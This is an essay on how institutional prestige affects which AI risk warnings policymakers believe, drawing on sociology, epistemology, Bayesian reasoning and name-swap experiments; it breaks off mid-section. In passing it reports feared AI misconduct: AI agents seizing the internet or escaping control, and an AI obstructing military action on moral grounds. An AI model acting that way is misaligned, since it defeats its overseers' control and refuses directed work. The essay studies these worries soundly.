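# How institutional prestige shapes which AI risk claims policymakers take seriously

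## What prestige means here and how an AI risk claim reaches a policymaker

Institutional prestige is how highly other people regard a university, company or research organisation. It matters in AI policy because few policymakers (elected politicians, civil servants and their staff) can check a technical warning themselves. Scientists, executives, campaigners and economists have all warned governments about AI, on subjects from engineered disease to mass unemployment, and they disagree about which dangers are real and which deserve attention first. Officials who cannot judge these claims on their merits have to rely partly on who is making them.

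The claim that an advanced AI system could escape its operators' control is received differently depending on who makes it. If it comes from an unknown blogger, a legislator's assistant has no particular reason to open the post. From Oxford, it sounds more like a finding. Two of the university's researchers told a House of Commons committee that AI could "kill everyone", and the student newspaper, Cherwell, put the university's name in its headline, *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI*. From the head of a company that builds such systems, the claim sounds like inside information, perhaps with some salesmanship mixed in. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reported a warning from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that if companies did not spend longer on safeguards, AI agents acting together might be capable of seizing the internet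 within a year, and perhaps within six months. A think tank fellow is more likely to tell policymakers how much priority to give the risk. In *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, Brookings, a Washington think tank, advises spending most effort on more urgent risks while still working to understand this one. By December 2026 the British leader Andy Burnham was giving the warning himself, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

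But Amodei gave a date, the Oxford researchers gave a death toll, and the Brookings piece included a ranking. Because the claims differed, comparing how audiences received them would not isolate the effect of the name. Most of the evidence on this subject has the same problem.

### Prestige, affiliation, expertise and credibility transfer

Prestige here means how highly others regard an institution or person, whether or not that regard matches their reliability on the matter at hand. In *The evolution of prestige*, the anthropologists Henrich and Gil-White (2001) explained it as deference that people freely give to those they hope to learn from.

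Affiliation is the institution named beside a person's name or on a document, such as a university or a current or former employer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%, and American television presented Coxon as a former employee of the company. The Daily Wire's conservative opinion piece *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* (2026) complained that a "random guy" had become an expert on nearly every channel overnight. The complaint is partisan, but it has a point, because viewers learned where Coxon had worked and had to guess what Coxon knew.

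They were guessing at expertise, the knowledge that makes someone reliable on a particular question. Expertise doesn't automatically carry over from one question to another. For example, someone who can train a language model may know very little about how an epidemic spreads.

People can have prestige without the relevant expertise. The campaign group ControlAI shows British parliamentarians a list of well-known people who consider extinction from AI a global priority. In ControlAI's *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*, an adviser recalls parliamentarians scanning the list and sometimes remarking, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." Gates is known for software and philanthropy, not for research on controlling AI. Experts can also lose standing when others disparage them, even though their knowledge hasn't changed. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts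 in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* One interviewee said that executives who oppose regulation often dismiss experts outside the industry as "old" and outdated, and hold up "the builders" as the people who really understand the technology.

Credibility transfer is the extra belief a claim gains from the institution attached to it when the content stays the same. The ControlAI adviser describes something close to this. When the adviser says flatly that AI poses an extinction risk, the parliamentarian asks "How so?", and the adviser has to prove the claim alone while lacking, by the adviser's own account, the authority to do so. If the adviser instead starts by citing Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies, and hands over the list of names, the parliamentarian settles down to listen. This is the clearest description available of the effect in a real meeting,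 but it comes from a campaigner's memory, with no count of reactions to the two openings. The content also differed slightly between them, because the fact that many well-informed people share a worry is itself some evidence for it, and it is reasonable to respond to that evidence.

### The dangers in dispute

A threat model is a specific account of how AI could cause harm, stating who or what would cause it, by what means, and who would be harmed. Most of the argument is about six threat models.

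- Biological misuse: someone uses an AI system's help to make a dangerous pathogen and releases it on the public.
- Cyberattack: criminals, states or AI agents acting on their own break into computer systems that companies and public services depend on.
- Loss of control: an AI system pursues ends its operators did not choose, and they can no longer stop or correct it.
- Discrimination and surveillance: employers, police forces or governments use AI to sort and watch people, and treat some of them unjustly as a result.
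- Job loss: employers replace workers with AI faster than those workers can find other work.
- Concentration of power: a few companies or governments gain, through their hold on AI, economic and political power that nobody else can check.

Loss of control is the special concern of the AI safety community, the researchers and campaigners who work on severe risks from advanced AI. Its nonprofits make the claim most bluntly. Bourgon, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told US senators in 2023 that human extinction was the most likely outcome of building smarter-than-human AI before anyone had worked out how to align it, meaning make it pursue the goals people intend. Some frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable systems, and several eminent university scientists make a softer version of the claim. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*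 (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects statements of this kind, including Senate testimony by Amodei and by Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal. Think tanks disagree about this risk. Omaar (2023), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, addressed the same group of senators as Bourgon under the heading "Fears about god-like AI".

AI labs and people concerned with national security do the most to raise the risks of biological misuse and cyberattack. Anthropic publishes reports on the malicious uses it has blocked, and Wasil and Durgin quote four senators who warned that AI could help in developing biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Cyberattack also becomes a loss-of-control risk when the attacker is an AI agent that nobody is directing. *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026), a briefing book from the Federation of American Scientists, associates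 that fear with people who expect superintelligence soon.

Concerns about discrimination and surveillance come mainly from the AI ethics community, the academics and civil society groups who study the harms AI is doing now. An ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that police, military and surveillance uses are ignored because text and image generators get outsized attention. Economists, business schools and some think tanks lead on job loss. Critics of the technology industry warn about concentration of power, and some of them see the loss-of-control warning as part of the problem. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff argue that stories of an imminent machine takeover distract the public and regulators from the economic and computing power that a few firms are already gathering. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius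 and colleagues treat the companies' control of the narrative as a threat to the rule of law.

This sorting is loose. In 2026, for example, Oxford's news pages carried three articles with different concerns. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) wrote about the need for better ways to measure the safety of advanced AI. In *The firms racing to replace people with AI*, De Neve (2026) wrote about companies that weaken themselves by cutting staff. In *AI’s existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) wanted the public to demand more than promises of growth from companies that call their own products an existential danger. An official who trusted Oxford would still have to choose among these concerns. If prestige tilts policy towards some dangers, it must be because policymakers listen to some of a university's people more than others, or because some kinds of institution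 outrank others.

### Routes into policy

A warning can reach a policymaker in several ways, and different people control each of them.

| Route | What happens | Who controls entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | Witnesses answer a committee's questions, usually in public | The committee's chair, members and staff |
| Advisory bodies | Outside experts write advice for a government | The minister or agency head who appoints them |
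| Staff and fellows | People inside an office advise it day to day | The office, and any outside funder who pays for the post |
| News | Officials read and watch the experts whom journalists choose | Reporters and editors |
| Private briefings | An outsider meets a politician or an aide | Whoever keeps the diary |
| Public comments | Anyone writes to an agency about a proposed rule | Nobody, though officials decide what to do with the comments |

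Private briefings are easier to get than one might expect. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that ControlAI, which started with no insider contacts and wrote to people cold, gave 140 introductory briefings to British parliamentarians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes one person who held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in Washington in two months of 2023. Persistence got them these meetings. ControlAI's adviser then relied on famous names during the briefings, which suggests that prestige may matter less for getting a meeting than for being believed in it.

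Policymakers need such meetings. A British MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and hardly anyone in the office has time to read about AI. Industry is much better placed than other groups to fill the gap. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023 had industry clients or employers. One of their interviewees said that some government roles have no funding unless a third party pays for them, and that companies can do so. Another, a former congressional staffer, thought that extra technical expertise in an office sometimes made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could be because the staff are better informed, or because they have adopted the industry's views.

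Public comment is the only route without a gatekeeper, since US agencies must consider the comments they receive before they issue a final rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. The researchers suggest that some commenters rely instead on assertion or on their own authority. Well-known companies may feel less need to cite sources, but a citation count can't establish that, or show whether officials were persuaded. Being able to comment also doesn't guarantee influence. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the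 binding text.

The routes also reinforce one another. ControlAI's adviser brings press cuttings to meetings, and parliamentarians ask to keep them. Andrea's *ControlAI 2025 impact report* credits the group's work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, though this is a campaign's account of its own success. Organisations can also pool their standing. FAS's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) came out of a forum in the US Capitol that the long-established federation held with the Future of Life Institute, a younger group that campaigns on AI risk. An official who meets the same warning in a newspaper, a briefing and a hearing may mistake a single source for three independent ones.

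### What distortion would mean

Distortion is a gap between the weight officials give a source and the weight its reliability on that question warrants. If two research groups have been right equally often about AI and cyberattacks, but a minister acts on one group's warnings twice as readily because it belongs to a famous university, the extra readiness is distortion. Officials can also distort in the other direction by giving a reliable but obscure source too little weight.

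Even when a famous scientist correctly warns of loss of control over AI, an official may become more certain than the scientist's knowledge justifies. If the official believes the warning because of the scientist's prestige, they would have believed a false warning just as easily.

It is reasonable to rely on a good source, and few policymakers could do their jobs otherwise. Jiménez and Mesoudi, in *Prestige-biased social learning*, point out that competence is often difficult or impossible to assess directly, so people look at whom others respect. How well this works seems to depend on feedback. In the experiment reported in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, prestige was a reliable sign of skill as long as participants had enough information about results. When that information was very poor, the link weakened, and several low-skill participants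 gained considerable prestige.

That finding comes from a learning task rather than from government, but it suggests that prestige should be a better guide to some threat models than to others. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so people can check who predicted them. Nobody has seen an AI system permanently escape human control, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Veiga's account, calls the likelihood, nature and timing of that risk "unusually ambiguous". Officials most need someone to trust on a risk like this, but they are also least able to tell whether that trust is deserved. The same uncertainty makes distortion very hard to measure, because a researcher would have to know how reliable a source is to show that officials overweight it.

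### Why policymakers might listen to prestigious people

If governments listen more to Oxford, Anthropic and Brookings than to everyone else, there are at least three possible explanations, and they have very different consequences.

Policymakers may listen to prestigious people because of their prestige. In seven of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, experts named status as a channel of industry influence, and one said that elected officials want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". These are the impressions of informed observers, not measurements, and most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on AI.

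Prestigious people may be heard because they know more. Wei and colleagues accept that industry experts often have real expertise, and one interviewee recalled a hearing at which a company's witnesses mixed helpful information with points that suited their employer. Geoffrey Hinton's reputation rests on decades of work on the kind of system now in question. When Representative Don Beyer said of existential worries raised by "Dr. Hinton or others" that "I don't think we can afford to ignore that", he may have been deferring to a famous name. But he may also have been reasoning quite well, since he added that even a one-in-a-thousand chance sometimes comes up. On that reasoning, he only had to trust Hinton enough to believe that the danger was not zero.

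Experts may instead be heard because they say what policymakers already want to hear. Politicians have their own worries about AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reports that at a congressional roundtable in April 2026, one member was concerned about federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data, another about pornographic images in a real person's likeness, and another about AI systems obstructing lethal military action on moral grounds. An expert who speaks to one of these concerns will find a policymaker willing to listen, and may gain prestige as a result. Companies can use this without corrupting anyone. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that firms can support people who sincerely hold views that match their own.

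The explanations predict different things. If prestige itself sways officials, changing only the name on a text should change how they judge it. If the cause is expertise, famous people should have less of an advantage when they speak outside their own subject. And if officials are mostly looking for agreement, they should lose interest in a prestigious source once its message becomes unwelcome. Something like that may have happened in early 2025, when, according to Brookings, policymakers at the Paris AI summit moved away from existential risk. Hinton had received a Nobel Prize only months earlier and was still giving the same warning. Much else had changed by then, including the US government, but the episode is some evidence against the view that prestige is enough.

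## Theories of why people judge a claim by its source

Sociologists, psychologists and philosophers have long studied how people judge a claim by who makes it. Some explain why people do this, and others ask when it is sensible. The classic works are not about AI, so applying them to AI risk claims is an inference.

### How a famous name gets a claim noticed and believed

An official has to notice a warning before believing it. The sociologist Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists got too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the gospel verse in which those who already have plenty receive more. One physicist was irritated when he was young to see famous people get the credit for things he had also worked out. After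 he became famous, he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas.

The same effect influences what people read. Merton cites a count in which any one chemist read only about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals. Scientists therefore used cues, including an author's reputation, to decide what was worth reading. In a study by the American Psychological Association, the author's identity accounted for 15% to 23% of psychologists' choices of what to read. Merton thought the habit partly justified itself, because people who expect a paper to be important read it carefully and get more out of it.

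Officials also receive more than they can read. If Merton's account applies to them, the main difference between a warning about AI from Oxford and a similar one from an unknown researcher will be whether anyone opens it, and this difference should grow as more people write about AI. Early attention should also bring an institution money and good recruits, which then bring it more attention, a process Merton called cumulative advantage. Six American universities had trained 22% of the country's doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but 69% of those who went on to win Nobel Prizes. That figure also suggests that the universities' reputations were partly deserved, since talented students went where other talented people were.

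Merton thought the effect helped science when it drew attention to good work, and harmed it when reputation became an "idol of authority". As an example of the harm, he described a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh that was submitted to the British Association for the Advancement of Science with his name missing. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, but found merit in it after learning who had written it. Because the text was the same both times, this is a very pure case of credibility transfer. However, it is a single anecdote, and Merton admitted that almost nothing was known about how often such things happened.

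Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested whether a name changes belief as well as attention by giving Yale students identical articles under different names. Some students read an article on atomic submarines credited to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and others read the same article credited to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across four topics, a net 23.0% of cases shifted towards the article's position under a trusted name, against 6.6% under a distrusted one. Both groups learned the facts equally well, so the name affected only whether they accepted the conclusion.

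The students' earlier opinions mattered about as much as trust in the author. Among students who had not already agreed with an article, 50% thought its conclusion was justified when it came from a trusted author. Among those who had agreed, 51% thought so even when the author was distrusted. This supports the suspicion that officials listen to experts who tell them what they already believe.

In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, the advantage of a trusted source disappeared within four weeks, when the net shifts in opinion were about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss proposed that people gradually stop connecting what they read with who wrote it. If officials do the same, a famous name should matter most for decisions made soon after a meeting, or when campaigners keep repeating it. But the main comparison rests on 61 students in one history course. The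 experiment also had no neutral source, so the initial advantage may have arisen because trusted sources such as Oppenheimer increased belief or because distrusted ones such as Pravda reduced it. Hovland and Weiss leaned towards the second explanation.

People rely on names more in some circumstances than in others. Chaiken (1980) contrasted persuasion through detailed study of a message with persuasion through simple rules, such as "experts are usually right." A name that triggers this rule is a source cue, which is information about the speaker that people use as a shortcut for judging a claim. A legislator with ten minutes and no particular stake in AI would probably rely on such cues more than a committee adviser who has to draft the bill.

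Philosophers have asked whether judging a claim by its source is fair to the speakers. In work on epistemic injustice, the wrongs people do one another as sources of knowledge, credibility excess means believing a speaker more than their knowledge deserves. Miranda Fricker's example is a family doctor whose patient asks questions that only a specialist could answer. Fricker thought it was a more serious wrong when prejudice leads a hearer to believe someone too little. José Medina replied that the two go together, because hearers compare speakers, and overrating one usually means underrating another. If Medina is right, a committee that overrates a lab's chief executive on job loss will usually also underrate a union official who disagrees.

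### How experts win and guard the right to advise

Much expert advice comes from people who know and support one another. The political scientist Peter Haas argued in the early 1990s that governments facing an uncertain technical problem turn to what he called epistemic communities. These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. They gain influence by explaining the problem and the options to officials, and they keep that influence when members take posts inside government.

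The AI safety and AI ethics communities both fit this description fairly well. On Haas's account, each should have the most influence while officials are unsure what to think, and that influence should show more in how governments define the problem than in any single decision. A government that sets up an office to test models for loss of control, for example, has already accepted one community's account of the danger. Haas's theory is less helpful for explaining which community wins when two disagree, as these do. It also implies that agreement within a community is weaker evidence than it looks, because members share training, assumptions and sometimes funders.

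Rival experts often argue about who counts as an expert. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, called this boundary work. Scientists describe science to the public in ways that exclude their rivals. They do this to extend their authority into fields that others claim, to deny that authority to competitors, or to keep outsiders from controlling their work.

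In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists wanted to shut out phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. William Hamilton, a critic of phrenology, challenged its champion George Combe to find one practising anatomist who would stake his reputation on it. Combe replied that the anatomists had already shown their contempt and could not judge fairly, and he told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. Edinburgh University refused him a chair, and the British Association would not let him form a phrenology section. Combe was wrong about skulls, so such boundary work can keep out nonsense, but an outsider who was right would have found Hamilton's challenge just as hard to meet.

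Scientists also move the boundary to suit the occasion. In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted to restrict scientific communication that might help the Soviet military, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences opposed this. The panel argued that university research was basic knowledge and had contributed very little to Soviet strength, but also argued in the same report that American technological leadership depended on that research. Science is both pure and applied, and the panel chose whichever true description served it at each point, so Gieryn did not accuse it of bad faith.

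One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described AI executives telling lawmakers that only "the builders" understand the technology. Executives who say this are shutting out competitors. A company that wants to avoid regulation has reason to blame criminals who misuse its models and to present its research as harmless. When it wants public money, the same company has reason to emphasise how powerful its models are. Opponents can dismiss safety researchers' threat models as science fiction, and those of ethics researchers as politics, without examining either. This boundary work changes which claims an official takes seriously before anyone has discussed the evidence.

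### How an outsider can choose between experts

When two AI experts contradict each other before a committee, its members cannot tell from their own knowledge who is right. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice in this position can ever have good reason to trust one expert over the other. He thought a novice could use five kinds of evidence: each expert's arguments, support from other experts, credentials and other appraisals, interests and biases, and past record.

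Novices struggle to judge an expert's arguments because they cannot check most of what the expert asserts. They can notice who answers objections and who avoids them, and answering objections is some evidence of knowledge. But a witness who answers quickly and smoothly may have been well coached. Credentials show that earlier experts judged someone to have mastered a field's methods and to accept its basic claims. An official can therefore treat an Oxford post in computer science as evidence of how other computer scientists judged the person's work in computer science.

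A source's interests are often easier to check. Goldman cites a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. He worries more about bias that runs through a whole field. Researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, and a novice who consults more people from the same field will hear the same exaggeration. An official could reasonably suspect AI companies of such exaggeration, because their products sound more valuable the more powerful they seem, and also safety groups, because their donors give out of worry.

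Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the best evidence of their expertise. Hardly anyone in 2000 could have worked out whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice can conclude that they have expertise without learning any astronomy. The novice can then place some trust in the people that expert trains or recommends.

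*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) argues that scientists have no special authority on technical questions outside their own specialism, and it counts a scientist from another field as an ordinary member of the public. It distinguishes contributory expertise, which is knowing enough to add to a field, from interactional expertise, which is knowing enough to discuss the field usefully with those who can add to it. People can have contributory expertise without formal qualifications. After the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the Cumbrian fells, for example, government scientists were reluctant to take advice from local sheep farmers, who knew a great deal about hill sheep and rainwater that the scientists needed.

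Someone who trains language models has contributory expertise in machine learning only. A think tank fellow who reads the research and talks to engineers may have interactional expertise. A welfare caseworker who has watched an automated system wrongly cut off people's payments may know more about that danger than either of them, but has the least impressive title. If officials judge claims by prestige, they are likely to make their worst errors about people like the caseworker.

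Collins and Evans also describe how certainty about research grows with distance from it. Specialists hear every counterargument and so stay unsure for a long time, while scientists in neighbouring fields, who learn of the work through summaries, become certain sooner. An official who asks an eminent scientist about a part of AI risk outside the scientist's specialty may therefore hear more confidence than the specialists have.

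The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term epistemic trespassing for experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack the necessary evidence or skill. Success in their own field can give them the confidence to do it. Ballantyne also recognised that many questions belong to several fields at once, as many questions about AI risk do. Whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, for example, depends on what the model can explain, how hard the laboratory work is, and what terrorists are trying to do. A machine learning professor who answers the whole question is trespassing on most of it, and a virologist would be trespassing on a different part. Officials would have no one to consult if they excluded every trespasser, but they can ask each expert only about the part that expert knows. They are less likely to do this the more an expert's fame impresses them.

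### What an endorsement is worth

Probability theory gives a way to state how much an endorsement should change someone's mind. Bayes' rule, in its simplest form, is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe how likely the official thought the claim was before hearing the endorsement, and the posterior odds describe how likely they should think it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the endorsement is if the claim is true than if it is false.

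Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that an AI model could give real help to someone making a pathogen. A research institute then endorses the claim. If the institute would endorse such a claim 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds become 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%.

| What the official hears | Likelihood ratio used | Belief afterwards |
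|---|---|---|
| One endorsement | 4 | about 17% |
| Three independent endorsements | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | about 77% |
| Three endorsements that all rest on the same report | 4 | about 17% |
| An endorsement from an institution that would endorse the claim whether or not it was true | 1 | 5% |
| One endorsement worth 4 that the official credits with 10 | 10 | about 34% |

Three endorsements based on one report count as a single endorsement because the second and third institutions would have repeated the report even if it was mistaken. Goldman proves the general point by splitting the likelihood ratio for two endorsers, X and Y, into two parts:

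ratio for both = [P(X endorses, if true) ÷ P(X endorses, if false)] × [P(Y endorses after X has, if true) ÷ P(Y endorses after X has, if false)]

If Y is just as likely to follow X when the claim is false as when it is true, the second part equals 1 and Y adds nothing. This holds even if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same for true and false claims.

Most endorsers are somewhere between copying and full independence. If a second institute reads the first one's report critically, it might endorse the claim 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false. Its endorsement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5, which raises the official's belief from 17% to 24%. The number of famous names on a statement matters much less than how many of the signatories would have refused to sign if the claim were false.

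Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle as a general truth and argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Copying can be informative, but only if the follower chose carefully whom to follow. If an institute chooses by checking past work, its decision to follow X is a reason to think better of X. An official who was unsure how reliable X was should then raise the ratio for X's own endorsement. An institute that follows X because X is famous passes on X's prestige but gives the official no new information.

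An institution's fame also has no value as evidence if the institution would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true. Warnings from the heads of AI companies raise this problem. Two officials might agree about how much Amodei knows and still disagree about how strongly his warnings count as evidence. One thinks a chief executive would not invite regulation without real cause for worry, so the warnings are strong evidence of danger. The other thinks talk of danger advertises the power of the product, so Amodei would say the same thing in either case and his warnings are almost no evidence. To settle this, the officials would need to learn what he would say if he thought the danger was small, rather than more about his technical knowledge.

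In these terms, distortion is the gap between the likelihood ratio a policymaker credits and the one that is warranted. An official who credits a famous institute with a ratio of 10 when 4 is warranted ends up assigning the claim a probability of about 34% instead of 17%. One who gives an obscure but equally good institute a ratio of only 2 ends up at about 10%.

The definition separates how officials treat a source from what they believed beforehand. An official who began at 50% and correctly applied a likelihood ratio of 4 would reach 80% and disagree sharply with a colleague at 17%, though neither has misjudged the source. So differences between officials, or between officials and the public, don't alone show distortion.

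Treating repeated endorsements of one report as independent evidence can mislead officials more than awe of a single institution. Even an official unimpressed by famous names could make this mistake. An official who is swayed by prestige and assigns a claim a likelihood ratio of 10 instead of 4 overstates the evidence by a factor of 2.5. One who counts three endorsements of the same report as independent uses a ratio of 64 instead of 4, which overstates the evidence by a factor of 16 and raises belief in the claim from about 5% to 77%.

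These numbers are invented for illustration. Estimating a real institution's likelihood ratio would require a record of it endorsing claims that turned out true or false, and no institution has such a record for the most extreme AI risks.

### The case for deference and the case against

Besides lacking the time and training to assess AI research, officials often cannot wait for scientists to agree. Collins and Evans observe that scientific consensus forms more slowly than political decisions are made, so politicians have to decide who the experts are while the dispute is still going on. Officials who refused to defer to anyone could still be wrong, because they would be relying on their own untrained judgment.

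Collins and Evans describe two public demonstrations from 1984 that show how badly non-specialists can misjudge technical evidence they see for themselves. Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel, and the flask survived. The board's chairman said that anyone not convinced by this would not be convinced by anything. But engineers had removed the wheels from the wagon carrying the flask, and there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels or rails could have made the crash more dangerous. Later that year, American agencies crashed an airliner carrying a fuel designed to reduce fires. Television viewers saw flames and concluded that the fuel had failed, although specialists thought some passengers could have escaped. A legislator watching a demonstration of a dangerous AI model could similarly overestimate or underestimate the risk.

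The best argument for trusting prestigious institutions in particular is that they have more to lose. If a university endorses a foolish claim, its reputation may suffer for years, while a blogger who makes a bad prediction can start again under another name. That risk should make the university check claims more carefully. It is then less likely to endorse a false one, which raises the Bayesian likelihood ratio of its endorsement. On this argument, prestige is itself evidence of reliability, and an official who ignored it would lose useful information.

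But an institution loses its reputation over an error only if people discover it. Evidence may never clearly refute a university that overstates or understates the danger of AI-driven extinction. Collins and Evans call subjects like climate change reflexive historical sciences, because what people do affects the outcome that scientists are trying to predict. AI risk is similar. If a government acts on a warning and no disaster follows, supporters can say that the policy worked and critics can say that there was never any danger, so neither side's experts have to lose standing.

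Machine learning researchers earn their reputations on problems with quick answers, where a new method either improves a system's performance or doesn't. Success on these problems proves that they can build AI systems, but not that they can predict how terrorists, employers or much more capable systems will behave in ten years. Mizrahi makes a more general case against deference in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases.

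Mizrahi's argument is of limited use to a sceptical official. If experts do no better than novices, the official, who is also a novice, has no reason to prefer their own opinion. The sensible response would be to hold every view about the distant future less firmly, including the view that nothing will go wrong. A reputation in machine learning also probably deserves some weight. Hinton and Bengio worked on neural networks for years while many of their colleagues thought the approach was a dead end. They were right about what the technology could become, which is more relevant to future risk than most scientific achievements are, though their judgment was about capability, not harm.

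The case for deference is therefore stronger when officials decide which warnings to investigate than when they estimate how probable a disaster is. Investigating a false alarm from a famous scientist takes some staff time, but treating that scientist's probability of extinction as a fact could misdirect a whole policy. Officials could also ask experts for predictions that come due within a year, such as which tasks AI systems will be able to do or what kinds of cyberattack will become common. This would give them the sort of record that Goldman recommended. Judging experts by that record would favour good forecasters over people with famous employers, although someone who is right about next year's systems could still be wrong about whether humans will keep control of them.

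## Experiments that change only the name on the text

Since Hovland and Weiss tested students in 1951, researchers have given identical texts under different names to civil servants, scientists and members of the public. If they assign the names at random, any difference in readers' judgments beyond chance must come from the name. No other design separates the effect of a prestigious name from the possibility that prestigious people write better reports. But this design can't show by itself that readers were wrong to respond to the name.

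### Government analysts and swapped authors

*Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein 2017) reports such an experiment on policy analysts in British Columbia's provincial government. The analysts read excerpts from research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, which lets couples pay less tax by sharing income on paper. They rated each excerpt on a four-point scale from "not credible at all" to "very credible". Half of them saw the true authors' names. For the other half, Doberstein randomly switched the names and left the text unchanged.

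One excerpt, from the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, was about the effects of raising the province's minimum wage. Analysts who knew its source gave it the lowest average rating of all the minimum wage excerpts. When it was credited to University of Toronto academics, its odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300%, according to Doberstein's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* in Public Health Post. Another excerpt was by University of Toronto economists, and analysts rated it very highly under their names. When it was credited to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, its odds of a higher rating fell by 68%.

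The two swaps had effects of similar size, although the percentages look very different. A rise of nearly 300% means the odds almost quadrupled, and a fall of 68% means they shrank to about a third. Suppose half of the analysts would call a text at least somewhat credible. Quadrupling the odds would raise that share to 80%, and cutting them by 68% would lower it to 24%.

Overall, analysts found academics most credible, think tanks less so, and advocacy groups such as the Canadian Labour Congress least. The pattern held elsewhere in Canada. *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2016) covers 701 analysts in four provinces and describes a "credibility bonus" for academic research and a "credibility penalty" for think tanks and advocacy groups. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017), which covers the three provinces added after British Columbia, confirms the original result and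 notes that sources seen as more ideological were much less credible.

In UBC Okanagan's *Do think tanks matter?* (2016), Doberstein complained that many analysts were taking shortcuts and giving academics "a free pass". But he also thought that most think tank reports were basically advocacy, and that analysts who sorted reports by source were being prudent, if perhaps too much so. An analyst who expects the Fraser Institute to oppose a higher minimum wage whatever the evidence should learn little from another Fraser report that opposes one. The analysts saw only an excerpt, so they couldn't check the data behind it and had good reason to ask who had collected that data. The experiment is therefore very good evidence of credibility transfer but much weaker evidence of distortion.

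If analysts treat AI the way they treat the minimum wage, officials will find a report on loss of control less credible when they learn that a campaign group wrote it, and more credible when a university publishes it. Doberstein's experiment is less informative about frontier labs, because the closest thing to a company among its sources was a small-business lobby, the Canadian Federation of Independent Business, which belonged to the least trusted group. Officials might distrust a lab in the same way, or trust it more for its technical knowledge.

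American civil servants seem to have similar preferences. In *Evaluating use of evidence in U.S. state governments*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked civil servants in three states to choose between pairs of programmes supported by different kinds of evidence. The civil servants preferred evidence from university researchers and from independent government teams. A government evaluation team has much less prestige than Harvard, but like a university it usually has no obvious stake in the answer. Perhaps officials are mostly avoiding partisans, and prestige in the ordinary sense matters less than it seems to.

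### Famous people and famous universities

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested whether names influence scientists judging work in their own field, who might be expected to need them less than officials do. The experiment used a real paper at a finance journal. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2002, wrote it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Other scholars had cited Smith's work about 54,000 times and Inoua's 42 times. The journal's editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper and showed them Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. Smith and Inoua both worked at Chapman University in California, so the experiment varied personal fame and kept the institution the same.

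The reviewers submitted 534 reports. The main comparison uses the 313 from people who agreed to review the paper before they saw any name:

| Author shown | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| Nobody | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

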